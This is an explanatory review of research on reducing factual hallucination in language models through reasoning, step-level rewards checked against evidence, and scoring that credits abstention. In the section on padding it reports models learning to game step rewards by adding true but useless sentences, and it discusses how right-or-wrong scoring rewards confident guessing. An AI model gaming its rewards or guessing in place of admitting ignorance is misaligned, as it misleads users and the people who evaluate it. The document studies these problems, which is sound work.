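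To measure what a model retained, the researchers turned each false statement into a multiple-choice question, such as where Mount Everest is, with the falsehood and three other plausible answers as options. They asked the question at several points during training and compared how often the model chose the falsehood before and after the reward. The rate rose by an average of 4.83 percentage points, but by only 0.17 points for false statements about questions left out of training. The models also became more likely to write the rewarded falsehoods.

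It made almost no difference, 0.08 points on average, whether the model had retracted the false statement in its reasoning. Trying an idea and abandoning it is useful in mathematics, but here the abandoned idea still affected the model. The effect was strongest on the hardest questions, and the models also became less likely to abstain when asked about the falsehoods they had been rewarded for.

A model could memorise the librarian's invented date in the same way. Atmakuru and Goyal found false facts in roughly 27% to 55% of the sentences in their models' reasoning, depending on the model and the questions, so there were many false statements that training could reinforce.

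The average increase was small, and choosing a false option from a list is different from stating it unprompted in conversation. After two passes through the training questions, the models' accuracy on new questions had also risen by an average of 3.2 points on TriviaQA and 8.9 points on the stories. Rewarding final answers can therefore improve a model's accuracy while reinforcing some of its mistakes.

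### The same model with reasoning on and off

Many recent models let users switch reasoning off or limit its length. Comparing the same model under different settings avoids differences between developers, because the model's stored knowledge doesn't change. Hu and colleagues made this comparison with their test, in which models choose between two similar scientists. *HalluWorld* made it with questions about a simulated grid world whose true state the researchers knew. The table gives the share of wrong answers.

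| Test | Model | Least reasoning | Most reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two scientists | DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.2% (off) | 10.6% (on) |
| Two scientists | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% (low) | 6.2% (high) |
| Two scientists | GPT-5.2 | 11.8% (low) | 10.3% (high) |
| Two scientists | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.5% (low) | 3.1% (high) |
| Grid world | GPT-5.5 | 4.8% (off) | 4.8% (high) |
| Grid world | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.2% (off) | 8.1% (maximum) |

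Reasoning removed almost three quarters of Claude's errors on the scientist test but slightly increased its errors on the grid world in *HalluWorld* (2026), mostly on questions about causes, where its error rate rose from 19.7% to 27.1%. Reasoning may help most when the model must recall facts that the question doesn't supply, as in the scientist test. Supplying those facts helped even more. When Hu and colleagues included both scientists' profiles in the question, Claude made errors on only 0.2% of questions at the low setting.

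*Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) compares Qwen3 models on TriviaQA with reasoning on and off. Reasoning corrected some wrong answers but also replaced some right ones with wrong ones, and average accuracy can hide these opposing changes. The paper attributes the new errors partly to the model confusing one person with another or elaborating on doubtful associations when its knowledge is uncertain.

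Results are also mixed for questions about things that don't exist. In *PhantomBench* (2026), reasoning models hallucinated more than other models, although they were more likely to abstain when asked directly whether something existed. Allowing more reasoning did not increase hallucinations, and GPT-OSS-20B hallucinated less at the medium reasoning setting than at the low one. This suggests that the extra errors come from some difference in how developers trained the models rather than from the length of the reasoning.

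### How reasoning helps a model recall facts

Reasoning seems to help models answer even questions that leave nothing to work out, such as "What is the name of the 10th King of Nepal?" *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested two Gemini 2.5 models and Qwen3-32B, taking up to 100 answers to each question. Reasoning consistently increased the chance that at least one answer was right. It did not help more on questions that required several steps than on simple ones, so the gain seems to come mostly from better recall.

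The first of the two causes they found is extra computation. When they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy on a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2%, close to the 27.9% with real reasoning. A single "Let me think." helped less, and very long filler eventually reduced accuracy. A step grader would have nothing to reward in this filler, even though it helps the model answer correctly.

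The second cause is that recalling related facts makes the right one easier to find. For example, the model named the wrong king of Nepal without reasoning, but reached the correct answer, Birendra, when it first listed the kings in order. The researchers took such facts from the reasoning, removed any that revealed the answer, and gave the rest to the model with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the benefit of reasoning when a question was scored as correct if any of many answers was right.

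Wrong answers were more common when the reasoning contained false facts. On the SimpleQA questions, 41.4% of answers were right when every checked fact in the reasoning was true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. On a second set of questions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Harder questions probably produce more errors in both the reasoning and the answers, but a gap remained when the researchers compared answers to the same question. They did not insert the false facts themselves, so something else about the flawed reasoning could have caused the wrong answers.

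Reasoning can only recover what a model has stored. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could usually supply it when shown the preceding text of the article. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four differently worded questions about it. Two of these questions reversed the direction, such as by asking which band played its first show at a certain club instead of where the band played its first show.

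The strongest models had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without reasoning they could not reliably recall a quarter to a third of them. In models trained to reason, turning reasoning on recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not otherwise recall, but only 5–20% of the facts they had not stored. The gains were larger for obscure facts, which are the ones models most often get wrong.

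These results refine the argument about unseen birthdays, because many errors about obscure people may involve facts that the model has stored but fails to retrieve. But Wikipedia covers fairly prominent subjects, and the model has probably stored a much smaller share of the facts about minor court cases or small-town librarians.

Training may not yet have taught models to make full use of reasoning when recalling facts. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), adding "think step-by-step" to the question raised GPT-OSS-20B's recall on two sets of factual questions by 1.1 and 1.3 points. The same prompt did not help on mathematics, perhaps because training on checkable problems had already taught the model to reason well there.

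### Separating the reasoning from the reward

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, looked for proof that reasoning and factual reliability trade off. They required evidence that a single change, with everything else held constant, meaningfully improves reasoning and meaningfully reduces factual reliability. None of the 58 sources they reviewed for this question, all available by the end of August 2026, provided it. They stress that this leaves the question open and does not show that reasoning training is harmless.

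Comparing a model's accuracy with reasoning on and off is not enough to determine whether reasoning training lowers or raises factual errors, because the training has already changed the model in both settings. Suppose a model answers 60% of factual questions correctly before reasoning training, and afterwards answers 50% correctly with reasoning off and 58% with it on. Turning reasoning on raises accuracy by eight percentage points, but the model is still two points less accurate than it was before training.

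Atmakuru and Goyal's control has a different limitation because the model was never trained on its falsehoods. The gap therefore includes any effect of training on a text as well as the effect of rewarding it. A closer comparison would use false statements about the same questions, taken from answers that training penalised.

To separate the two effects, researchers could train copies of one base model on the same factual and mathematical questions, with the same amount of computation:

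| Copy | What it writes in training | What earns a reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | The answer only | A right answer |
| B | Reasoning, then the answer | A right answer |
| C | Reasoning, then the answer | A right answer and true statements in the reasoning |

Comparing A with B would show the effect of learning to reason under a fixed reward, and comparing B with C would show the effect of the reward when both models reason. Yu, Li and colleagues recommend a similar experiment with randomly assigned rewards and several training runs for each, since a single run can turn out unusually well or badly.

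The researchers would need to test every copy, and the original model, on the same new questions with reasoning on and off. They should count right answers, false answers, abstentions and unusable replies separately. Otherwise they could mistake a greater willingness to answer for a loss of knowledge, as with o3, or a formatting failure for a false belief. If C made fewer false statements than B while giving as many right answers, the improvement would be due to grading the steps.

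## What happens when each step is checked against evidence

Since 2025, several teams have trained models with rewards for both supported statements and right answers, which is close to the comparison between copies B and C. These experiments are the most direct test of whether process supervision can reduce factual errors, because the step grader can use a source instead of relying on its memory. Li and Ng blamed final-answer rewards for the low scores of existing reasoning models and designed one such method, Factuality-aware Step-wise Policy Optimization (FSPO), as a remedy.

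### How FSPO scores a sentence

FSPO builds on group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm DeepSeek used to train R1-Zero. GRPO gives each answer a score, called the advantage, which is the number of standard deviations its reward is above or below the group's average. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, needs a second model, usually about as large as the first, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves memory and computation. Both algorithms limit how much a single update can change the model.

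In plain GRPO, every word of an answer has the same advantage. FSPO changes this in four steps:

1. It splits the reasoning into sentences.
2. A checking model compares each sentence with evidence, in this case passages from Wikipedia. A sentence scores +1 if the evidence entails it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it, and 0 if the evidence does neither. Phrases such as "Wait" also score 0.
3. FSPO adds the average sentence score to the answer reward, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It calculates the advantage from the total.
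4. It reverses the sign of the advantage for some sentences. A contradicted sentence in an above-average answer becomes less likely, and a supported sentence in a below-average answer becomes more likely. All other sentences keep the advantage of the whole answer.

Suppose a model writes four five-sentence answers to the earlier question about the imaginary library. Answer A is the original reply with its arithmetic corrected. The passage contradicts its sentence about donated books, doesn't mention the librarian who appears in another sentence, and supports the other three.

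| Answer | Total number of books | Supported, neutral, contradicted | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right | 3, 1, 1 | 1 + 0.4 = 1.4 | +0.54 |
| B | Right | 5, 0, 0 | 1 + 1.0 = 2.0 | +1.36 |
| C | Wrong | 3, 0, 2 | 0 + 0.2 = 0.2 | −1.09 |
| D | Wrong | 3, 1, 1 | 0 + 0.4 = 0.4 | −0.82 |

In answer A, the three supported sentences keep their signal of +0.54, while the signal for the false sentence about the donated books flips to −0.54. Plain GRPO would have reinforced that sentence, so FSPO works as intended here. But the librarian's invented date is neutral and keeps its +0.54, so training makes it more likely. The only penalty for including it is a slightly lower average, which reduces answer A's reward from 1.5 to 1.4.

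A checker that also had the town's records would score the date −1, and FSPO would then discourage it. The method can therefore remove an invented detail only if the evidence covers it. Penalising every neutral sentence would also discourage true sentences that the evidence doesn't cover.

As a side effect of the sign reversal, a supported sentence can earn more credit in a bad answer than in a fairly good one. In answer C it gets a signal of +1.09, twice as strong as in answer A, because C is further from the average. But FSPO can learn from a question that the model always gets wrong, as long as some of the wrong answers contain more supported sentences than others. R1-Zero learned nothing from such questions.

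### Large gains at first, smaller ones in a rerun

Li and Ng trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 2,000 questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages. They mixed in about 8,000 mathematics problems, for which they used plain GRPO. The models received only the questions, so they had to answer from memory, while the checker used the passages. Each training run took about a day on four processors.

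| Model | HaluEval-QA | TruthfulQA | HalluQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 48.0 → 83.0 | 38.2 → 58.4 | 39.5 → 52.0 | 65.2 → 89.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 38.4 → 64.7 | 36.7 → 54.0 | 32.0 → 50.0 | 73.2 → 89.4 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.7 → 67.1 | 26.4 → 41.1 | 12.2 → 42.0 | 77.5 → 86.2 |

Every score rose, but the table compares trained models with untrained ones, so it can't show how much of the gain came from checking sentences. The Qwen base model's 48.0% on HaluEval-QA is about what guessing would achieve, and any training that taught it to follow the instructions and put its answer in the required place would have raised that score. The models also made large gains on GSM8K mathematics problems, for which nobody checked sentences against evidence, and those gains show how much they improved for other reasons.

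Li and Ng made a fairer comparison by training the Qwen base model with plain GRPO on the same data. FSPO stayed ahead on HaluEval-QA and MATH-500 during training. It also beat a version that added the sentence scores to the reward but never reversed a sign, so the detail about which sentences were wrong seems to have helped. Increasing the number of evidence-checked questions from 1,000 to 2,000 improved results on HaluEval-QA, but using 4,000 or 8,000 gave mediocre results. The models probably learned a more general habit, because more questions should have kept helping if they had mainly been learning new facts.

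Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, reran FSPO alongside plain GRPO on three other models, largely following Li and Ng's setup. Each cell in the table shows the score after GRPO, then the score after FSPO.

| Model | HaluEval-QA | TruthfulQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 51.1, 54.3 | 19.6, 18.7 | 9.7, 10.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 69.8, 73.4 | 54.5, 49.1 | 17.8, 18.7 |
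| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 69.8, 68.9 | 40.3, 41.1 | 23.8, 25.2 |

On the 4-billion-parameter base model, FSPO beat GRPO by about three points on HaluEval-QA and fell about one point behind on TruthfulQA. This model also started at 48.0% on HaluEval-QA, but FSPO raised it only to 54.3%, far below the 83.0% in the original study. On the instruction-trained Qwen model, FSPO scored more than five points below GRPO on TruthfulQA. Of these tests, FSPO was ahead with all three models only on HotpotQA, which also supplied the evidence-checked training questions.

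The rerun isn't a decisive refutation, because it used different base models and somewhat different mathematics data. The researchers who ran it were also promoting a competing method, so they had less reason to find the best settings for FSPO. Still, if a method reliably removed factual errors, its results should not depend so heavily on the model and the test.

### Fewer errors because of more refusals

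In FSPO, a sentence with one true claim and one false claim gets a single score. *KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) checks smaller units, using GPT-4o-mini to break the reasoning into individual facts and compare each with the most relevant entries in a knowledge base. The fact reward is the share of facts that the knowledge base supports. Unlike FSPO, this method treats an unsupported fact the same as a contradicted one, so the librarian's date would always lower the reward. But it gives the whole answer a single total, so the training signal doesn't show which fact was wrong.

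KnowRL combines this fact reward with a reward for using the required format and a reward for the final answer that gives some credit for refusing to answer. In the headline result, KnowRL lowered the rate of false answers from a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, distilled from R1, by 20.3 percentage points on 300 questions from SimpleQA. The table shows how the shares of right answers and refusals changed, and how each part of the reward contributed. The share of right answers is 100% minus the shares of false answers and refusals.

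| Reward during training | False | Refused | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 78.0% | 20.3% | 1.7% |
| Format only | 74.0% | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Format and supported facts | 80.7% | 17.3% | 2.0% |
| Format and final answer or refusal | 60.7% | 37.3% | 2.0% |
| All three (KnowRL) | 57.7% | 40.7% | 1.7% |

The model answered five of the 300 questions correctly both before and after training, so errors fell only because it refused more often. When Ren and colleagues repeated the test with five answers per question and some randomness in the sampling, false answers again fell, from 62.5% to 48.3%, while correct answers went from 3.2% to 2.8%.

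The fact check contributed little to this. Without the reward for right answers and refusals, it led to more false answers than the format reward alone. Adding it to the other two rewards lowered the error rate by three percentage points, or nine questions, which could easily be chance. On a Chinese version of SimpleQA, adding it raised the error rate from 41.0% to 58.3%.

This does not prove that checking facts is useless, because the model knew so few of the answers in SimpleQA that better reasoning could hardly have raised its score. Rewarding supported facts did help on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, where the model scored 47.5% with the format and fact rewards and 39.4% with the format reward alone. A stronger model, tested on facts that it partly remembers, might benefit more.

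### Staying close to a supplied text

Checking reasoning against evidence may be easier to justify when the model can read the evidence too. In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave small reasoning models a passage and a question about it. On questions about news articles, a judge model found that the passage supported 92% of Qwen3-1.7B's answers, but only 28% of its chains of thought had no unsupported sentences. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, the figures were 67% and 6%. Many of the unsupported sentences had little to do with the answer.

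Such errors can do harm later, even when the first answer is right. For cases in which the model had reached the right answer despite a false step, Nie and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write new questions where the same mistake would matter. The distilled model gave unsupported answers to 59% of them and Qwen3-1.7B to 49%. These rates are worst cases, because the researchers kept only the question that caused the most errors from each set of five candidates.

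The training method FaithRL uses the same checker as FSPO but assigns rewards differently. If the final answer is wrong, every sentence of the reasoning gets −1. If the answer is right, each sentence gets +1 or −1 depending on whether the passage supports it. When the checker rejects a sentence, for example the fourth, the model also keeps the first three and writes a new continuation. Both versions start with the same three sentences, so any difference in their rewards must come from what follows.

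The table gives averages over five sets of questions. The first number in each cell is the percentage of answers that the passage supports, and the second is an accuracy score based on the reference answer.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | FSPO | FaithRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 66.2, 44.9 | 77.3, 38.7 | 69.5, 54.2 | 79.8, 62.3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 81.3, 60.2 | 80.0, 63.7 | 81.7, 61.5 | 83.5, 65.1 |
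| Qwen3-1.7B | 90.1, 69.3 | 81.8, 69.9 | 90.2, 69.5 | 91.5, 73.7 |

FaithRL had the best averages on all three models. For Qwen3-1.7B, though, it raised the share of supported answers by only a little over one point. Most of its advantage over GRPO came from the fact that GRPO, which rewarded only final answers, lowered that share by more than eight points.

Most of the improvement in the weakest model's support rate depended on making it try again. Without retries, the rate was 67.2%, barely higher than before training, although accuracy still improved by about nine points. Showing the model a better continuation may therefore matter more than scoring the sentences in a bad one.

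The reasoning also contained fewer unsupported sentences, though some remained. On the news questions, the share of unsupported sentences in the distilled model's reasoning fell from 21.0% to 7.5% when its answer was right and from 40.6% to 13.9% when it was wrong. For Qwen3-1.7B, the shares fell from 8.3% to 5.4% and from 19.7% to 11.5%, respectively. Some of the remaining errors may be the checker's mistakes, since it had a recall of 83% and a precision of 86% when compared with human annotations of 200 replies.

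These gains carried over only partly to questions without a passage. After FaithRL, the distilled model scored 50.1% on HaluEval-QA, slightly below the 50.9% it reached with GRPO and no better than guessing. On TruthfulQA it scored 39.7%, compared with 33.3% after GRPO. Learning to follow a text helps a model summarise a contract or answer questions about a report, but it doesn't teach the model new facts to recall when there is no text.

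In *FaithRL*, Gui, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a different method with the same name, which penalises unsupported steps but preserves credit for valid partial reasoning. They too report fewer hallucinations without a loss of correct answers.

### Padding and shortening

A model that earns a point for every supported sentence can raise its average score by writing more of them. Suppose an answer has three supported sentences and two contradicted ones, which gives an average of 0.2 under FSPO's scoring. If the model adds 15 supported but useless sentences, the average rises to 0.8, although both false statements remain.

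Nie and colleagues saw their models learn this trick. In one example, the question was whether the director of *Wild City* or the director of *Codine* was born earlier. The distilled model wrote a long chain of thought in which most sentences were true but hardly any helped to answer the question. It repeatedly named the two directors, Ringo Lam and Henri Colpi, and added that this "aligns with" the information provided. It mentioned both birth dates but never compared them, and it described Colpi as "active" from 15 July 1921, the day he was born.

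To discourage padding, FaithRL compares each sentence with all the earlier ones and finds the most similar. If the similarity is above 0.9 and the passage supports the sentence, the reward drops from 1 to 0.8 for the first repetition of that earlier sentence and by another 0.2 for each further repetition, reaching zero at the fifth. A separate penalty applies to repeated strings of words. Depending on the model, the similarity check detected padding at rates of about 10% to 16% during training.

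This penalty discourages paraphrases, but a model could still pad its answer with distinct sentences that are true but irrelevant. Removing the penalty lowered the distilled model's support rate from 79.8% to 77.9% and its accuracy from 62.3% to 61.1%, so padding was not the main source of error in these experiments. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that larger models may exploit step rewards in other ways. This is untested, because none of the teams that trained models to write supported reasoning used models with more than 14 billion parameters.

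Measured error rates can also fall because a model writes less. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained models at Meta to decide whether posts broke a policy. When they rewarded only the right decision, the explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50. The measured rate of factual errors also fell, although the models did not become better at basing their decisions on the policy. Liu and colleagues attribute the fall largely to the shorter explanations, which contained fewer statements that could be wrong.

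KnowRL's models also wrote much shorter replies after training. Ren and colleagues interpret this as the models detecting when they lack knowledge and no longer writing at length in those cases. The rise in refusals makes this plausible, but shorter reasoning would also leave fewer facts to check. Reporting the number of true and false statements in each answer, along with its length, would make these explanations easier to tell apart.

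### Agreement between answers as a substitute for evidence

Most questions don't come with a Wikipedia passage, so Hu and colleagues check against the model's other answers instead. Their method, SSC-GRPO, uses the several answers that GRPO already generates for each question. If a model usually gets a fact right but makes a mistake in one answer, its other answers should contradict the mistake.

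For each step, the model in training judges whether each of its other answers supports the step (+1), contradicts it (−1) or does neither (0). Answers with a correct final result have a weight of 0.8, and the rest 0.2. If four correct answers support a step and three wrong ones contradict it, the step scores 4 × 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 2.6. SSC-GRPO then makes the training signal more favourable for steps with high agreement. The signal changes by only 5% for a step that scores one standard deviation above the average for its answer, and the method never reverses the signal's sign.

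The case for SSC-GRPO is based on an experiment with 2,500 questions. A large model found the first harmful error in each wrong answer and decided whether it conflicted with the context or was a "factual hallucination". It then rewrote each factual mistake as a separate question. If the original model answered this question correctly, Hu and colleagues concluded that it had known the fact but the surrounding reasoning had misled it.

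For Qwen3-4B-Instruct, 22.8% of all answers contained an error about known facts, 3.8% reflected missing knowledge and 7.1% conflicted with the context. The first type made up nearly 70% of the wrong answers. With a second judge model, the share was about 59%.

This finding concerns mistakes in mathematics. It does not show that most errors about people or sources can be corrected without looking anything up, which would be very encouraging for process supervision. The instructions to the judge model define a factual error as a mistake in arithmetic, algebra or the use of a theorem, such as 7 × 8 = 54. In one of the paper's examples, a model lists the proper divisors of 220 correctly but adds them up to 304 instead of 284. The questions came from the BOBA dataset, which *AReaL boba RL 7B* presents as training data for mathematical reasoning. Ant Ling lists olympiad problems and a set of logic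 puzzles among the dataset's sources.

By the definitions used here, these are mostly logical errors. Unsurprisingly, a model can get a sum wrong in the middle of a long solution and still do it correctly on its own. The experiment doesn't show that a model that invents a librarian's starting date would give the right one if asked separately. The test with two similar scientists showed that some errors about people do disappear when the model is asked separately, but its cases were designed to confuse the models, so it can't show how often this happens in general either.

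SSC-GRPO reduced these errors in the mathematical dataset from 22.8% to 16.9% of answers. On the three factual tests in the rerun, it beat plain GRPO by 0.6 to 2.6 points for every model. The gains are small but more consistent than FSPO's, and the method needs no evidence. SSC-GRPO made training about 45% slower.

However, agreement between answers is a weaker standard than evidence. If the model gives the same wrong date every time, the method misses the error, as SelfCheckGPT does, and training would reinforce it. The judgements of whether answers contradict each other are also unreliable. GPT-4.1 agreed with only 71% of the contradictions flagged by one Qwen model and 76% of those flagged by the other.

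### Medical and legal databases

Another approach limits the model to steps that a database contains. A knowledge graph stores facts as links between entities, such as a disease and a gene associated with it. In *SCPRM*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a step grader to guide a search through two such graphs. One covered diseases, genes and microRNAs, small molecules that regulate genes. The other covered crimes, legal provisions and penalties in Chinese criminal law.

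A step in this system means following one link. If a question asks which microRNAs are connected to breast cancer through a gene, the search should go from the disease to a gene and then to a microRNA. A route through an unrelated symptom might reach the same microRNA by luck. The grader estimates the probability pᵢ that each step is risky and the probability w that the route is heading towards the kind of entity that the question asks for. Its score for a route is the logarithm of

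(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₖ) × w

One bad step lowers the score of everything that follows, as with the product of step probabilities that OpenAI used in 2023. If three steps have safety probabilities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9, their average is 0.63, but their product is only 0.08. Chen and colleagues wanted to prevent good later steps from making up for a bad one, because they consider that unacceptable in medicine and law.

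The best version of the grader ranked a good route above a bad one 95.3% of the time in the medical graph and 88.1% in the legal one. An ordinary process-supervised reward model built on the same 8-billion-parameter model did so 91.8% and 86.7% of the time. In the full search, the top three results included a right answer for 85.0% of medical questions and 82.3% of legal ones. The best competing systems, which used GPT-4o-mini without training a grader, scored 83.1% and 81.3%. These leads of one or two points are no larger than the variation between the grader's own runs.

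The graph does more than the grader to prevent invented facts here, because the search can only use links that are already in the graph. The grader only has to judge whether a route fits the question. Even so, about 15% of the medical questions had no right answer in the top three results, and users would still have to choose among the three. GPT-4o-mini generated the questions from templates that matched the graphs, whereas real patients and lawyers would ask about things the graphs leave out. The search has no correct route to find for those questions, and if a link in the graph is wrong, the grader has no independent source to correct it.

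## Whether models can be trained to admit what they do not know

When no link in a knowledge graph answers a question, a search should return nothing. A language model that lacks a fact can similarly write "I don't know". A model that abstained whenever it was unsure would satisfy the weaker reading of "eliminate". Whether models abstain depends heavily on how developers score their answers.

### Why right-or-wrong scoring favours a guess

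In OpenAI's 2025 paper on hallucination, Kalai and colleagues compare language models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. They prove that guessing is the better strategy on such an exam whatever the test-taker believes. As long as some answer might be right, giving it earns more than zero on average, while "I don't know" always earns zero.

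On a test that gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know," a random guess at a birthday earns an average of 1/365 of a point. Over 365 such questions, a model that always guesses should score about one point more than a model that admits its ignorance, but it will also give about 364 false dates.

Kalai and colleagues also looked at ten widely used benchmarks, nine of which marked answers right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, has a language model rate replies from 1 to 10, but its rubric suggests that an admission of ignorance may score below a fair answer that contains hallucinations. They therefore argue that new tests of hallucination will achieve little while developers compete mainly on tests that give no credit for uncertainty.

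The same incentive exists in training. Like these benchmarks, R1-Zero's correctness reward gave 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Suppose a model answers a question 16 times, with one lucky guess, seven wrong guesses and eight admissions of ignorance. Under DeepSeek's scoring, the lucky guess gets a signal of +3.87 and the other fifteen answers each get −0.26, so training discourages admitting ignorance exactly as much as guessing wrong.

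### A stated confidence target

Kalai and colleagues' remedy is to tell the model, in the instructions for each question, how confident it should be before it answers. If the target is t, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses

t / (1 − t)

points. A model whose answer has a probability p of being right then earns, on average,

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t, so answering pays only if the model is more confident than the target.

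| Target t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score at 80% confidence | Average score at 30% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.8 | +0.3 |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.6 | −0.4 |
| 0.75 | 3 | +0.2 | −1.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1.0 | −6.0 |

The first row is ordinary right-or-wrong scoring, under which even the 30% guess pays. A model that is 80% confident should answer at every target in the table except 0.9. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but its formula gives 3. With a penalty of 2, guessing would already pay at 67% confidence.)

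Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, and the American SAT once used them. Kalai and colleagues add that the instructions should state the confidence target, and that established benchmarks should adopt this practice. If the penalty is hidden, a model that guesses often scores best under a small penalty and one that often declines to answer scores best under a large penalty, so the ranking depends on an arbitrary choice. If the instructions state the target, a single model can be best at every target. Testers can check this by asking the same questions at several targets and comparing the shares of right and wrong answers. The model never has to state its confidence as a percentage, which would produce unnatural sentences, such as saying it is 1/365 certain of a date.

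This only works if the model can tell roughly how likely it is to be right. If it is 90% confident in answers that are right 60% of the time, it will answer when the target is 0.75 and lose an average of 0.6 points per question. The scoring is also crude, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. A model that knows only that a birthday is in autumn could usefully say so, but it would get no partial credit.

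### Withholding the least certain answers

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and use a grader to determine when to withhold its answer. Uesato and colleagues tried this in their 2022 experiments on grade-school mathematics. Their system chose a solution as usual, but withheld it if the grader, a reward model, scored it below a threshold. They set the threshold so that the system skipped a fixed share of the problems.

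With a process-supervised reward model, skipping 30% of the problems cut final-answer error on the rest from 14.1% to 2.7%. Skipping half cut it to 1.5%. (The paper's introduction sets the 2.7% beside an error rate of 12.7%, but that figure belongs to a different system.)

The system also lost many right answers by skipping problems. If it answered all of 1,000 problems, it would get 859 right and 141 wrong. Skipping 300 leaves about 681 right and 19 wrong, so the system gives up 178 right answers to avoid 122 wrong ones. Skipping another 200 gives up about 189 more right answers to avoid only 11 wrong ones. Skipping the first 300 might suit a tutoring program, but skipping the next 200 would seldom be worthwhile.

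Step labels made no visible difference to how much error fell when the system could skip questions. If the language model had first imitated human-written solutions, error fell about fivefold, whether the reward model was trained on step labels or on final answers. For a language model trained only on final answers, it fell about threefold. Uesato and colleagues suggest that a reward model can estimate its confidence better when solutions contain fewer wrong steps, though they say this needs more study. If they are right, sound reasoning helps a system decide which questions to skip, even without step labels.

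This may not extend far beyond mathematics, because a grader would withhold an invented date only if it recognised that the subject was obscure.

### Rewarding "I don't know" during training

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models to abstain on their own. Their reward depends only on the final answer, with +1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. This matches a confidence target of 0.5. For comparison, they trained the same models with a binary reward, which gives −1 for both abstentions and wrong answers.

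Both versions use GRPO, so each answer's signal depends on the other answers in its group. The table shows the signal for "I don't know" in three groups of four answers.

| Answers in the group | Binary reward | Three-way reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 wrong, 2 "I don't know" | 0 | +1.00 |
| 1 right, 2 wrong, 1 "I don't know" | −0.58 | +0.30 |
| 2 right, 1 wrong, 1 "I don't know" | −1.00 | −0.30 |

The binary reward never encourages abstention. The three-way reward encourages it when wrong answers outnumber right ones and discourages it when the reverse is true. Wei and colleagues describe abstention as penalised in every group that contains a right answer, but the second row is an exception. This is desirable, because a model that is wrong twice as often as right should abstain at a target of 0.5.

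They tested the method on four sets of factual questions, with and without documents retrieved by search. Each cell below gives the average percentages of right answers, false answers and abstentions, in that order. The abstention percentage is 100% minus the other two.

| Model | Documents | Before training | Binary reward | TruthRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | 22.7, 61.4, 15.9 | 28.6, 70.6, 0.8 | 18.6, 12.9, 68.5 |
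| Llama3.1-8B | No | 32.1, 53.1, 14.8 | 36.7, 63.3, 0.0 | 31.0, 20.5, 48.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | 38.6, 46.5, 14.9 | 47.9, 50.1, 2.0 | 37.6, 14.6, 47.8 |
| Llama3.1-8B | Yes | 37.7, 54.1, 8.2 | 52.2, 47.7, 0.1 | 44.4, 18.8, 36.8 |

The binary reward almost eliminated abstention. It produced the most right answers in every row, but in three of the four rows the model gave more false answers than before training. Atmakuru and Goyal's experiment therefore shows that reinforcement learning that rewards only right answers can remove a model's existing tendency to abstain.

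TruthRL cut false answers by 61% to 79%. It mainly replaced them with abstentions, since correct answers fell slightly in three settings and rose clearly only for Llama with documents. The paper's headline result, a fall in false answers from 43.5% to 19.4%, comes from one of the four tests of Llama with documents.

A model could reduce wrong answers by a similar amount by refusing questions at random, but it would lose right answers at the same rate. A comparison with R-Tuning, an older method, shows that TruthRL did better than that. In R-Tuning, researchers find the training questions that a model never answers correctly, in this case in 256 attempts, and teach it to reply "I don't know" to them. Without documents, the Llama model trained with R-Tuning abstained on 46.6% of questions, nearly as often as with TruthRL. But it got only 19.9% right and 33.5% wrong, so it was much worse than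 the TruthRL model at choosing which questions to skip.

Even so, about 40% of the answers that the TruthRL models gave without documents were false. One would expect this from a target of 0.5, which rewards answering whenever a model is more likely right than wrong. At a target of 0.9, the Llama model would score −154 points per 100 questions, while a model that never answered would score zero. A developer building a medical or legal assistant would presumably need a much larger penalty for false answers in training.

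Retrieval did not solve the problem either. Before training, giving Llama the retrieved documents raised its right answers by 5.6 points, but its false answers also rose by one point because it abstained less. Qwen's false answers fell by about 15 points but still made up nearly half of its replies. Kalai and colleagues expected search to have this limit, because right-or-wrong scoring still favours guessing when a search fails to find the answer.

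None of these gains required step grading. KnowRL's fact checks likewise added little to its reward for final answers and refusals.

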